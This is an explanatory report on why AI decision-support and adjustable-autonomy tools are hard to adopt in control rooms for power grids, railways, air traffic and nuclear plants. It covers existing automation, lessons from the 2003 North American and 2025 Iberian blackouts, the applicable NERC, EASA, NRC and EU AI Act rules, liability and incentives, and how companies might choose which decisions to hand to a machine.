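# Explainable and adjustable-autonomy AI for critical infrastructure operators: why it is hard to adopt and what adoption takes

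## What control-room operators do today, and what already runs automatically

Critical infrastructure means the networks and installations that a society cannot do without for long. Mussi, Losapio and colleagues (2024), in *AI for the operation of critical infrastructures*, count power grids, railways and air traffic management among them. The company that runs such a network (the network company) supervises it from one or more control rooms. Operators there watch the network around the clock, decide on or approve the actions that keep it within its limits, and are accountable for the result.

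Network companies and researchers are now trying to bring artificial intelligence (AI) into control rooms. Many of their designs are decision-support tools, which propose or compare actions but leave the operator to decide and act. Some go further and offer adjustable autonomy, in which the machine's authority can rise or fall during operation. Because operators remain responsible for the proposals they accept, the designs usually include explanations of why the system proposes what it does. How much these tools could help depends on what operators do today and how much of the network already runs without them.

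### The layers of control

Engineers commonly sort industrial control equipment into levels using the Purdue model. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in six other countries, applies the model to AI. On a grid or a railway, the levels correspond roughly to the following equipment.

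| Level | What sits there | Examples on a grid or railway |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Field devices that measure or move something | Current sensors, circuit breakers, the motors that move railway points |
| 1 | Local controllers | Protection relays, substation controllers, railway interlocking |
| 2 | Local supervisory systems | SCADA (software that collects measurements and sends commands), operators' displays |
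| 3 | Supervision and support across sites | Data archives, simulation tools, recommendations to operators |
| 4–5 | Business networks | Maintenance contracts, staff planning, accounts |

Air traffic control fits the scheme less well, since pilots carry out most of the controllers' instructions. According to CISA, companies typically use predictive machine-learning models on levels 0 to 3 and large language models, the technology behind chatbots, on levels 4 and 5. Its guidance puts recommendations to operators on level 3. An AI assistant for a grid control room would therefore sit above several layers of equipment that keep working whether or not anyone consults the assistant.

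### What already runs without the operator

Much of an infrastructure network runs automatically, even when there are people in its control room. A protection relay in a substation measures the current and voltage on a line and opens the circuit breaker within a fraction of a second if the readings match those of a fault. When a railway dispatcher requests a route, the interlocking holds the signal at red until the points along the route are locked in position and no other train has a conflicting route.

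Frequency control works continuously. When a large generator fails, demand exceeds supply and the frequency of the whole grid starts to fall below its target (50 Hz in Europe). Other power stations automatically raise their output within seconds, and slower reserves then restore the frequency. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017), the European rulebook for operating transmission grids, has separate sections for the "frequency containment reserves" that stop the fall and the "frequency restoration reserves" that reverse it. Operators can activate some of the slower reserves themselves.

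Public transport engineers use a scale from 0 to 4 to grade how work is divided between people and machines. It is one of several scales for levels of automation, meaning how much of a task the machine does and with what human consent. Marot, Rozier and colleagues (2020) present the scale alongside their own plans for the French grid in *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators*. Grade 1 is "manual operation with automatic protection", which also describes much of what happens in a grid control room.

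The blackout of 28 April 2025 in continental Spain and Portugal shows how quickly a power grid can collapse. The *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), presented by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission companies, gives a timeline in seconds. Generators with an output of 355 MW disconnected in Granada at 12:32:57. Another 727 MW disconnected at 12:33:16 and 928 MW one second later, as rising voltage set off one disconnection after another. At 12:33:21 the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco opened. Automatic load shedding, which cuts off customers to stop frequency from falling, also acted, but it could not stop a collapse caused by excessive voltage.

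Operators in Spain manually switched the shunt reactors, which lower the voltage. They had disconnected some earlier, when oscillations in the grid caused periods of low voltage. At 12:32 about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in service, and the cascade progressed too quickly for operators to connect the rest.

Faster switching might not have prevented the blackout. ENTSO-E's summary of its findings (2026) attributes it to a combination of factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control and the rapid disconnection of generators. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish network company, maintained that its reactors had worked correctly and that static devices cannot replace the dynamic voltage control that power stations were required to provide. The company had an interest in defending its own conduct, but the panel also found that voltage support from conventional generators was ineffective.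 The trade publication Enlit reports that the investigation considered the automatic activation of equipment such as reactors. The first large disconnection and the separation from France were 24 seconds apart, too little time for an operator to make a considered decision, even with an AI assistant. An assistant could help in the hours before such an event, or with problems that develop over minutes.

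### Written rules and learned behaviour

The automation described so far follows rules that engineers wrote down. An engineer can look up a relay's setting, compare it with the requirement, and test the relay with currents just below and just above the threshold. The rules can still be wrong. The panel that investigated the Iberian blackout found many protection settings that diverged from the requirements or did not suit the system's needs, but it could establish this by comparing written values.

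In machine learning, by contrast, a training procedure adjusts a model's internal numbers until its outputs fit a body of data, and no engineer writes the rule that connects input with output. In reinforcement learning, which many research projects on grids and railways use, the system learns by trial and error, usually in simulation, to choose actions that earn a high score. The finished model may be as repeatable as a relay, giving the same output for the same input. But a correct answer for one state of the network is weak evidence that the answer for a slightly different state will be correct, and there may be no threshold to look up.

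CISA names two further problems. A model can lose accuracy when conditions move away from its training data, which engineers call drift. People also have trouble diagnosing errors or auditing the system when they cannot follow how the model reached its output. A relay setting can also become outdated as the grid changes, but an engineer can read the setting and see why it no longer fits.

Control rooms already use AI. The 2024 paper by Mussi and colleagues traces expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, back to a 1989 review and reports that they remain common in commercial grid products. Some control rooms have since added learned models. Hydro-Québec in Canada, for instance, uses decision trees and neural networks to assess the stability of its grid. Newer proposals would give learned models a more direct role in choosing actions.

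### Three decisions that people still make

Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, examined operators' decisions with companies from three sectors: RTE and TenneT for electricity, Deutsche Bahn and the Swiss Federal Railways (SBB) for rail, and NAV Portugal for air traffic. The networks have little in common physically, but operators in all three have to choose among a very large number of possible actions before a deadline, based on uncertain forecasts.

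A power grid is congested when a line or another element exceeds its limits, or would exceed them after an outage. The operator looks for a remedial action, a step that removes or prevents the violation. The operator can change how lines connect at a substation so that current takes another path, move generation from one power station to another (redispatch), use batteries, or limit consumption by a few per cent. The shift operator normally decides. Where the problem involves several control centres, field teams or neighbouring companies, operational rules specify a lead operator in advance.

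Operators' main tool is a simulator. Marot and colleagues, who work at RTE, the French transmission company, describe operators who think of a possible solution, enter it into the simulator by hand and check the result, guided mostly by experience. Forecasts in five-minute steps cover the next few hours. That account dates from 2020, but *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) still describes manual exploration and limited access to automated decision support. Operators have to relieve overloads without wasting renewable generation or paying for more emergency redispatch than necessary. Switching a line takes effect quickly, but starting a power station can take hours. Acting early on a forecast may mean paying to prevent a problem that would never have happened.

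When a train breaks down or a signal fails, a railway dispatcher in a regional operations centre reschedules the traffic. The dispatcher can change a train's speed, route or platform, or the order in which trains pass a junction. Infrastructure managers, train companies and maintenance teams all help carry out the new plan. The dispatcher may have to decide within minutes after an accident or technical failure, but can have anywhere from minutes to a few hours to respond to a temporary obstruction.

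When a late express and a punctual freight train approach the same junction, a dispatcher has to decide which goes first. Sending the express first limits the delay to its passengers, but the freight train may then miss its slot further on and hold up regional trains in the next district. Dispatchers make such trade-offs many times a day, on networks where local changes spread. SBB runs more than 12,000 switches and 32,000 signals, and the German network carries over 40,000 train journeys a day, according to the 2024 paper by Mussi and colleagues. Dispatchers have software, such as SBB's Rail Control System, but rescheduling remains mainly manual. The full rescheduling problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method finds the best answer to every large case in a practical time.

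**Splitting or merging airspace.** Air traffic services divide airspace into sectors, each with its own controllers. When traffic builds up, a supervisor can split a sector so that each team handles fewer aircraft, then merge the parts again when traffic eases. Mussi and colleagues found this to be the clearest case of a single person making the decision. The supervisor consults several separate platforms and has no integrated tool for comparing ways to divide the airspace.

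Some of these decisions are made one to two hours ahead, for example when the air force has announced it will use part of the airspace. Others are made within minutes, after a controller falls ill or a neighbouring sector fills up. Splitting a sector reduces the load on each team but needs more staff. Admitting more aircraft to a sector uses its capacity better but puts more strain on its controllers. Late route changes help with the immediate problem but make traffic less predictable for everyone who planned around the earlier routes.

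### The N-1 rule and an overloaded line

Grid operators prepare for failures using the standard N-1 rule, which requires the grid to withstand the loss of any one element, such as a line, a transformer or a generator, without a violation of operating limits that spreads. N stands for the grid with all its elements available. Operators monitor both the current flows and the flows that would follow each plausible outage, because a grid with no current overloads can still fail the N-1 test.

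In an example with invented numbers, two parallel lines each carry 575 A, well below their 1,000 A ratings. One line fails and its whole load moves to the other, which now carries 1,150 A. (In a real grid, some of the current would take other paths.) The remaining line can tolerate this for 20 minutes, while the current heats the conductor and makes it expand and sag towards the ground. Protection equipment then disconnects the line, and its load moves to other lines, which may overload in turn.

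Network companies use such allowances. A rule text published by NESO, the electricity system operator for Great Britain, requires a common assessment of outage risks to cover "transitory admissible overloads". If the remaining line can carry 1,150 A for 20 minutes, and the operator has a remedial action that works within that time, the company may accept the risk of the outage and act only if it happens. Without such an action, the operator has to reduce the flow beforehand.

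In the example the operator can switch equipment at a substation to divert enough current. The switching takes 5 minutes to complete. The last time to decide is the deadline for the action's effect minus the time the action takes to carry out:

20 minutes − 5 minutes = 15 minutes after the alarm.

One manual simulation takes 3 minutes, so the operator can study at most five options before the deadline for a decision, and will probably have time for fewer. An operator who spends 3 minutes finding out what has failed and another 3 on the telephone to a neighbouring control centre has 9 minutes left, enough for three simulations. The operator must also check each result, because an action that relieves one line may overload another.

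Different actions for the same overload have different deadlines. If a power station in the example needed 30 minutes to change its output, the operator would have to decide at least 10 minutes before the alarm, and so could use that station only as a precaution, based on a forecast. The same subtraction works on a railway, where the deadline may be when a train reaches the last junction before an obstruction.

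Marot and colleagues describe a scenario with no single correct solution, in which two such problems compete. At 7:00 an operator sees trouble forecast in one area around 9:00, with three corrective actions available. Trouble is also forecast in a second area around 8:30, where the only available action is preventive and must start within a couple of minutes. That action could make the first area less secure, and the forecast behind it may be wrong. In the first area, waiting may be the best choice, since the forecast problem could disappear by 8:00.

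To handle either case, the operator needs situation awareness, which is knowing the state of the network, what that state means and what will happen next. In the overloaded-line example, the operator must notice the 1,150 A, understand that it comes from the loss of the parallel line, and foresee the disconnection after 20 minutes. A tool that offered a good switching action without conveying any of this would leave the operator with little basis for accepting or rejecting the action.

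### Why operators want help

Experience narrows the search considerably. A grid operator who has seen a similar overload before will probably simulate the right action first, and three or five attempts are then plenty. Unfamiliar grid states are harder to handle, and they are becoming more common. Wind and solar output varies with the weather, and Marot and colleagues report that flow patterns now shift even within a year, so the usual remedy may no longer work. An operator can need months of training to learn a different part of the network. Grid2Op, a simulator that RTE built for research, has more than 65,000 distinct discrete actions, which suggests how many possible actions operators have no experience with.

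Railways face similar pressure from traffic. SBB plans to increase its capacity by 30% by 2040, on a network that Mussi and colleagues (2024) call the densest with mixed traffic in the world. More trains on the same tracks leave less slack in the timetable to absorb delays, and construction and maintenance have to fit into it too.

The tools add to the work. Control rooms have gained applications and screens one at a time, and grid operators now supervise dozens of screens. Marot and colleagues consider up to about ten applications manageable. Beyond that, operators focus much of their attention on deciding which alarm matters and combining information from programs that use different formats. Most of these programs also assess one moment at a time, so operators must work out for themselves how an action at 8:00 will affect the options at 9:00.

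Conventional optimisation software, which researchers have studied for decades, could take over part of this search, but it can be slow when a problem combines many yes-or-no switching choices with adjustments to generation. A trained model does most of its computing beforehand, so it can propose an action quickly. In the overloaded-line example, that would leave more of the 15 minutes for checking. This speed is the main technical argument for learned systems in the control room, and it is a reasonable one. Marot and colleagues also suggest, as an ambition rather than a measured result, that an assistant could limit the rise in the cost of running the grid to a few per cent, when that cost might otherwise double.

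Most of this evidence comes from companies and researchers developing such assistants. It consists largely of descriptions of the work, with few measurements of how often operators run out of time or choose a poor action. Still, the companies know their own control rooms, and complaints about scattered tools recur across the sectors. It is less certain that AI would reduce the load. CISA warns that false alarms from an AI system can distract operators and lead to further human error. An assistant that arrives as a separate application on another screen would also add to the scattered tools operators already complain about.

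## Finding out what the law and the safety rules require

A network company that wants an AI assistant in its control room first has to find out which rules apply. Power grids, air traffic and nuclear plants have stricter rules than most industries, partly because their failures affect people and companies that had no part in them. Customers cannot switch to another grid when theirs is badly run, so regulators set standards for them. Mistakes can also kill people, as in July 2002, when two aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany and all 71 people on board died. German investigators found that one controller was covering two workstations that night and that maintenance work had disabled the visual warning of conflicts between aircraft.

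### The 2003 blackout and mandatory standards

Many of the rules for North American grid control rooms stem from the blackout of 14 August 2003, which affected an estimated 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces its start to FirstEnergy, a power company in Ohio. At 14:14 the company's alarm software stalled, and nobody in the control room realised. The server running the software failed at 14:41. The software, still stalled, moved to a backup server, which failed at 14:54. Technicians restarted the main server at 15:08 and believed they had fixed the fault, but did not check with the operators that the alarms were working.

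At 15:05 the grid still met the N-1 rule and could have withstood any one of more than 800 possible failures. Over the next 36 minutes three high-voltage lines failed after touching overgrown trees, although none was loaded above its rating. Other companies phoned to report lines tripping. An operator had already dismissed one such report, which did not match what his tools showed. At 15:42, 88 minutes after the alarm fault began, a dispatcher recognised that the alarms had failed. The wider blackout started a few minutes after 16:00.

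FirstEnergy's operators took the absence of alarms to mean that the grid was healthy. An AI assistant that stopped updating without a visible sign could mislead operators in the same way.

In *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) attributed the blackout to what people and organisations decided, did and failed to do, not to the software. NERC was the industry body that wrote the operating standards, but it had little power to enforce them. The standards were voluntary and often vague, and a company that failed an audit did not have to fix the problem. The task force's leading recommendation was to make the standards mandatory, with penalties. Congress passed the necessary law in 2005, and the first mandatory standards took effect in 2007.

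More than a decade after the blackout, NERC addressed the alarm failure directly in a further standard, *Real-time Reliability Monitoring and Analysis Capabilities*, which requires grid operators to have a monitor that notifies control-room staff when the alarm software fails. NERC considered the 2003 report, among other documents, when it drafted the rule. Companies can choose the technology. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) gives the example of a "heartbeat" monitor, which checks for a regular signal from the software and raises a warning when the signal stops.

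### Four questions to answer in order

A company can work through the rules by asking:

1. Who is legally responsible for operating the network?
2. Who in the control room needs a licence or certificate?
3. What must the company or a regulator approve before a change?
4. What must the company record?

The order is practical because a company has to know who is responsible before it can tell whose licence or approval it needs, and the records have to show that it met the other conditions.

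Regulators set conditions beforehand and inspect records later, and they rarely approve individual actions such as switching a line. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* proposes that a regulatory officer assess whether the final decision complies with established standards. No official could review a remedial action within the 15 minutes available in the overloaded-line example, so for urgent decisions a company would have to build that check into software or carry it out afterwards.

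### A grid control room in North America

NERC registers companies for particular functions. A transmission operator runs the lines, a balancing authority keeps supply equal to demand, and a reliability coordinator oversees a wider area. The registered company is responsible for meeting the standards, no matter who supplied its software.

**Certificates.** NERC's *Operating Personnel Credentials* requires these companies to staff their real-time positions with people who hold a valid NERC certificate. Someone without a certificate may perform the position's reliability tasks only under the direct supervision of a certified operator at that position, who keeps "ultimate responsibility" for those tasks. The standard does not mention software. A decision-support tool fits the standard easily because a certified operator still makes the decision. If the tool acted alone, it would be unclear whether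 the operator was supervising it or had stopped performing the task.

NERC has a separate standard for automatic schemes that detect predetermined grid conditions and take corrective action. The reliability coordinator must review each scheme before it goes into service. This review would be much harder for a learned model, which has no written list of conditions and actions to check.

For decision-support software, the company itself usually approves the change. NERC's cybersecurity standards require the company to authorise and document changes to the configuration of important control systems. HSI's *AI in the Control Room*, a blog post from a training vendor, applies this to every change in an AI model, which the company would have to document, test, review and approve. That reading is cautious, because the standard was written with installed software and version numbers in mind. A company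 that retrains a model every week would need to decide, preferably with its auditor, whether each retraining counts as a change. The company may also have to revise its training, since NERC's *Operations Personnel Training* requires a systematic programme for system operators.

**Records.** For the certificate rule alone, the company must keep a list of its real-time positions, the operators assigned to them, their certificates and the work schedules. It must keep this evidence for three years or for the time since its last audit, whichever is longer.

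None of these standards forbids an AI adviser. NERC's white paper on AI in real-time operations is guidance and adds no requirements.

### State regulators ask where utilities use AI

NERC's standards cover the reliability of the high-voltage grid. State regulators, who oversee utilities' prices and service, have started to ask where utilities use AI at all.

On 17 September 2026 the New York Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to file a complete inventory of their AI uses, and their policies and procedures, within 60 days. According to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, the commission will compare those procedures with commonly accepted AI governance frameworks. The order lists risks including hallucinations, misconfiguration, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness". WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026) reports that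 utilities will have to file twice a year and that the commission will use the results to decide what further regulation is needed. The commission's chairman acknowledged that some uses may benefit New Yorkers overall.

Connecticut may follow, since its attorney general and consumer counsel petitioned the state utility regulator for a similar review in October 2026. WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026) describes a request for details of each AI system, the level of human oversight and the protocols governing its use.

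The AI uses that New York utilities and officials have described are mostly inspections, outage prediction and customer service. But the commission's definition of AI includes systems that make recommendations "influencing real or virtual environments", so a utility with a congestion adviser would have to list it in the inventory. The commission will learn from the inventory which systems exist, but not whether their advice is good or how often operators follow it, unless it also asks for that.

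### An air traffic service in Europe

In the EU, an air traffic service provider needs a certificate from its national authority or, in some cases, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). The provider is responsible for its equipment, procedures and staffing. Controllers hold personal licences, with ratings for the type of control they do and endorsements for the unit where they work. The *Conceptual Framework* describes controllers and flight planners as bearing "the ultimate responsibility for operational safety".

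Approval of changes is more formal than on a North American grid. The provider must notify its authority of a planned change to its functional system (its people, procedures and equipment) and assess the safety of the change. If the authority decides to review the change, the provider must wait for approval before putting it into service. An assistant that proposed when to split a sector would alter how the supervisor works, so it would probably count as a change even if it sent no commands. The provider must also keep the safety assessment, and it must report certain safety occurrences, normally within 72 hours.

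EASA is adding requirements specific to AI. Its first proposal, published in November 2025, covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes a team that describes the requirements as high-level and independent of any particular technology, and notes that the proposal leaves the existing rules for each sector unchanged. Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, explains that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would connect the framework to the rules for individual parts of aviation. Until EASA takes that step, an air traffic service has a general framework but no final text on how to apply it to a sector-splitting tool.

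In September 2026 EASA had yet to reply to public comments on the first proposal, though the comment period had closed in March, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. The proposal covers systems that assist or cooperate with people. In June 2026 EASA extended its separate concept paper to reinforcement learning and to what it calls Level 3 systems (advanced automation), where the human user may be remote or absent. A developer using reinforcement learning for air traffic would find EASA's thinking mainly in that concept paper, which is a weaker basis for investment than a rule.

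Some certification work has continued despite the slow progress. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* cites EASA's AI programme manager as saying that the agency was working on several AI certification projects under special conditions. One of them, a system that detects other aircraft, could have received certification early in 2026.

### A nuclear control room in the United States

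The rules for nuclear plants are the strictest on all four questions. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the company that runs the plant and, separately, the individual operators. Under the main staffing rule, 10 CFR 50.54, only licensed operators and supervised trainees may manipulate the reactor's controls. A plant with one operating reactor needs at least two senior operators and two operators on each shift. Whenever the reactor is running, a senior operator must be in the control room and another licensed person must be at the controls.

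The same rule also covers equipment, other than the controls, that may affect the reactor's power. People may use it only with the knowledge and consent of the licensed operator at the controls. An AI tool that displayed a forecast or recommended an action could comply. A tool that adjusted reactor power by itself would conflict with the rule's basic assumption, so the company would need an exemption or a different licensing basis.

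A separate rule, 10 CFR 50.59, determines when the company can change the plant without asking the NRC. The company must seek a licence amendment if, for example, the change would more than minimally increase the likelihood of an accident, or could cause an important component to fail with a result the safety analysis had not considered. The second test is hard to apply to a learned model connected to plant equipment, because engineers would have to describe how the model could fail. The company must keep its written evaluation and records of changes to the plant until the licence ends.

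An assistant that reduces workload does not by itself allow a company to employ fewer operators, but the NRC accepts other staffing levels when the evidence supports them. In 2021 it approved a plan by NuScale, a developer of small reactors, for three licensed operators to run up to 12 reactor modules from one control room. The version of Part 53, the NRC's newer framework for advanced reactors, proposed in 2024 went further and let applicants justify staffing from the plant's design. A May 2025 executive order required the NRC to overhaul its regulations within 18 months, so anyone planning a control room in late 2026 should check the current text.

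### What the EU AI Act covers

Network companies in the EU must also consider the AI Act, which places most of its duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, and for infrastructure it covers AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Annex III does not list railways or air traffic.

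Article 3 defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety or property. A recital, which guides interpretation but does not bind, describes the infrastructure category more narrowly, as systems that directly protect people, property or the infrastructure's physical integrity, but that the infrastructure can function without. Its examples are water-pressure monitors and fire-alarm controls in data centres. These definitions come from the Act as adopted in 2024, so a company should check them against the amended version.

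It is unclear whether a congestion adviser is a safety component. A company could argue that the adviser mainly saves money, that the operator makes the decision, and that protection relays still disconnect an overloaded line. The opposing argument is that remedial actions are meant to prevent violations that could end in a blackout, and that an operator with little time may accept a bad proposal. The Act's definition of a safety component includes components whose malfunction endangers people, even if their main purpose is economic.

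The answer probably depends on what the company uses the tool for. If a separate simulator has already found five actions safe and the tool only ranks them by cost, the company has a good case that the tool falls outside the category. It would be much harder to exclude a tool that operators rely on to check whether the grid meets the N-1 rule. Many of the tools that researchers now propose fall between these two cases, since they search for actions but leave the final check to the operator.

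Article 6(3) also exempts a listed system from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares for a human assessment. Software that sorts old switching logs might qualify. An adviser that selects which actions the operator sees would be less likely to, since the selection can materially influence the decision. A developer that relies on the exemption has to document why it applies. Mandarà and Gogni, in *Digital Omnibus On AI*, report that the European Commission proposed to drop a further duty to register exempted systems in an EU database.

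A company that develops its own high-risk tool has the duties of both a provider, the Act's term for the developer, and a deployer, its term for the user. As provider it must manage risks, document the system, build in automatic logs and test for accuracy and robustness. For the infrastructure uses in Annex III it can assess its own compliance, without an outside certifier. As deployer it must assign oversight to competent people and keep the logs for at least six months. If the system causes a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, the provider must notify the authorities within two days of learning of it.

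**Human oversight.** Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
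- interrupt the system so that it stops in a safe state.

For a congestion adviser, a safe stop could mean that operators return to their usual simulator. Making sure that operators can disregard its advice is harder. A "reject" button is easy to add, but if the adviser proposes an action two minutes before the deadline for a decision and a simulation takes three, the operator has no time to check the proposal. A company would struggle to call that oversight effective, even though the button works.

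The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026. *The National Law Review* reported that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026. The law moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A grid company therefore has until December 2027 to determine whether its adviser is high-risk.

The Act deals with rail and aviation mainly through their own safety laws. Most of the Act's duties do not apply directly to AI safety components covered by the EU's railway interoperability rules. Instead, the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes future rules on railways and air traffic management. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for its rulemaking, names those requirements as a reason for the work. Article 14's requirements may therefore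 reach railway dispatchers and air traffic supervisors later than grid operators, and in different wording.

### Whether regulation is the main obstacle

The rules restrict some uses of AI much more than others. US nuclear rules largely prohibit an AI system from adjusting reactor power without a licensed operator's consent. European air traffic rules delay the use of AI more than they forbid it, because a provider may need approval for a change while EASA is still writing the requirements. Neither the NERC standards nor the AI Act bans AI tools that advise operators in a grid control room. The *Conceptual Framework* reports that a transmission company already uses one such tool, GridOptions, in its control room.

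The Act's high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027, so they cannot have directly blocked anyone yet. The prospect of these duties can still deter investment, particularly when a company cannot tell whether they will apply to it. No study appears to have measured how much each obstacle matters, so this comparison is based on the content of the rules and how companies are likely to respond.

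Missing standards are one of the stronger candidates, because a company can face a clear duty without an accepted way of proving that it has complied. The AI Act, for instance, requires an appropriate level of accuracy but relies on technical standards to explain how a developer demonstrates this. Mandarà and Gogni report that the Commission wanted to delay the high-risk duties until it had confirmed that such standards and guidance were available. The European Parliament preferred fixed dates, which the final law contains. The *Conceptual Framework* also finds that current schemes for assessing trustworthy AI need to be specialised further for critical systems.

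**Liability.** A company also has to consider who pays when advice turns out badly. The EU's new product liability directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. It covers harm to individuals, including damage to their private property. It does not settle how a network company and its supplier share the cost of an outage, so they have to negotiate that in their contract. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability.

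In the United States, courts often limit what customers can recover from a utility after an outage, but a utility can lose that protection if it was grossly negligent. In 1981 New York's highest court upheld a jury's finding of gross negligence against Consolidated Edison over the 1977 blackout in New York City. In a case like that, an AI assistant's logs could be evidence that an operator rejected a proposal that would have prevented the outage, or accepted a bad one without checking it. Either possibility might make a cautious company decide against using an assistant.

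Aviation staff have similar worries. CAPA reports that 66.7% of respondents to an EASA survey on the ethics of AI rejected at least one of the scenarios put to them, and that accountability was among their concerns. They accepted AI for analysis and assistance but wanted clear rules on responsibility, according to Money.ro's *Putem avea încredere în zborurile de pasageri asistate de inteligența artificială?* The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants humans to remain the sole decision-makers. It has an interest in protecting pilots' jobs, but people who will be held responsible also have good reason to ask for control.

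**Incentives.** Network companies often gain little from greater efficiency, while an outage can cost them a great deal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant saves €2 million a year in redispatch. The company passes most of this to customers and keeps 10%, or €200,000. A major outage would cost the company €100 million. The assistant stops being worthwhile for the company if it raises the yearly probability of such an outage by more than:

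€200,000 ÷ €100,000,000 = 0.2%, or one extra outage in 500 years.

If the company could keep the whole €2 million, the threshold would be 2%, or one extra outage in 50 years. A trial of a few months could not distinguish either figure from zero. The calculation leaves out outages the assistant might prevent. Including them could reverse the result, but they are just as hard to demonstrate.

This caution is partly justified. The task force estimated that the 2003 blackout cost the United States between $4 billion and $10 billion, and customers bore much of that cost. The task force also warned that regulated companies would not spend money on reliability unless regulators assured them that they could recover it through electricity rates. By the same reasoning, regulators could give companies more reason to test an assistant and train operators to use it by assuring them that they can recover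 those costs.

### How clear rules can help

The history of the 2003 blackout supports the view that clear rules make adoption easier. The task force found that ambiguous policies had let companies perform at varying levels. The later rule on alarm monitors is clearer, requiring that operators be notified when the alarm software fails. Auditors can check whether this happens, and suppliers and companies know what to build and buy. A comparable rule for AI could require a visible warning whenever an AI adviser has stopped updating or is working with old data.

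Clear rules also make it easier for a manager to approve a project. If something goes wrong, the manager can show that the company followed an accepted standard instead of having to defend a personal judgement, although this is not a complete defence. Bailey reports that EASA expects its proposed framework to encourage what the agency calls "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas", but there are no results yet.

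A clear rule can still require the wrong thing. A regulator might require a written explanation for every recommendation an AI tool makes, which is easy to audit but of little use to an operator who has no time to read it. Companies and regulators will write better requirements if they know which decision the tool supports and how long the operator has to make it.

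## Choosing which decisions to hand over, and how much authority goes with them

A network company that has worked through the rules must still decide what the AI system will do. A plan to "use AI for congestion" is too broad, because managing congestion includes forecasting flows, noticing overloads, finding remedial actions, choosing one and sending the switching commands. A company could give a machine nearly all the forecasting and none of the switching. Researchers who study how people work with machines call this division of work "function allocation".

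### Listing and rating the decisions

The company can start by listing the decisions its operators make during a shift. For each one it should ask:

- What happens if the action is wrong or comes too late?
- Can the operator undo the action, and how quickly?
- How much time passes between the first sign of trouble and the last time to decide?
- Are the measurements complete and up to date, and do past records contain similar cases?

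The table shows how the answers might look for a grid. The ratings are invented, and a real company would set its own with its operators and engineers.

| Decision | If it is wrong | Undoing it | Time to decide | Data | The machine's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast this afternoon's overloads | Operators prepare for the wrong problem | Easy | Hours | Good on ordinary days | Makes the forecast |
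| Switch equipment to relieve a line | Another line may overload | Minutes | 15 minutes | Good, and a simulator can check the result | Proposes actions |
| Start a power station | Wasted money, or too little power later | Hours | Hours | Depends on the forecast | Compares costs and risks |
| Connect a shunt reactor when voltage jumps | Voltage may fall too low | Seconds to minutes | Seconds | Good if the local sensor works | Acts by a fixed rule |
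| Cut power to a district to prevent a wildfire | People lose power, or a fire starts | Hours | Minutes to hours | Incomplete | Gathers information |

The ratings can conflict. A serious consequence is a reason to keep a person involved, but a very short deadline may make that impossible. For the shunt reactor, engineers can get around the conflict by writing a simple rule and testing it in advance.

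Poor data can rule out an otherwise attractive use of AI. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a utility that wants to predict transformer failures but has records of only a dozen, which alone may be too few to train a model. Simulated data can fill the gap, but the paper puts the combined inaccuracies of simulation at around 10%, and simulations often leave out unusual cases that occur on real grids.

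### How Idaho National Laboratory rated AI uses

Stewart and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, describe a method for rating consequences. Its nine criteria include the size and duration of an outage, safety, damage to equipment, cost, and how hard it becomes for people to reason about the system. For each use of AI, they consider what would follow from various attacks, such as someone feeding the model false sensor readings. They also rate what a utility loses by doing without AI.

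| Use of AI | Consequence if the AI is compromised | Consequence of not using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting when equipment needs maintenance | Lowest | Low |
| Locating or detecting faults | Moderate to high | High |
| Controlling the grid autonomously | Highest | Moderate |

According to these ratings, a utility would miss fault detection most. Fault detection is mainly analysis, and people can check the result before they act on it, although a wrong location could still send a repair crew to dig in the wrong place. Autonomous control has the worst consequences if it fails, and a utility would lose only a moderate amount by going without it. A utility that accepted the ratings would therefore start with analysis.

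The ratings are the authors' judgement. They assume that an attack has succeeded and don't estimate how likely that is. The authors also warn that a use they rank as moderate could rank as high in another company. A network company that borrows the method should consider ordinary errors as well as attacks, since a model can give bad advice after the grid changes, even without an attacker.

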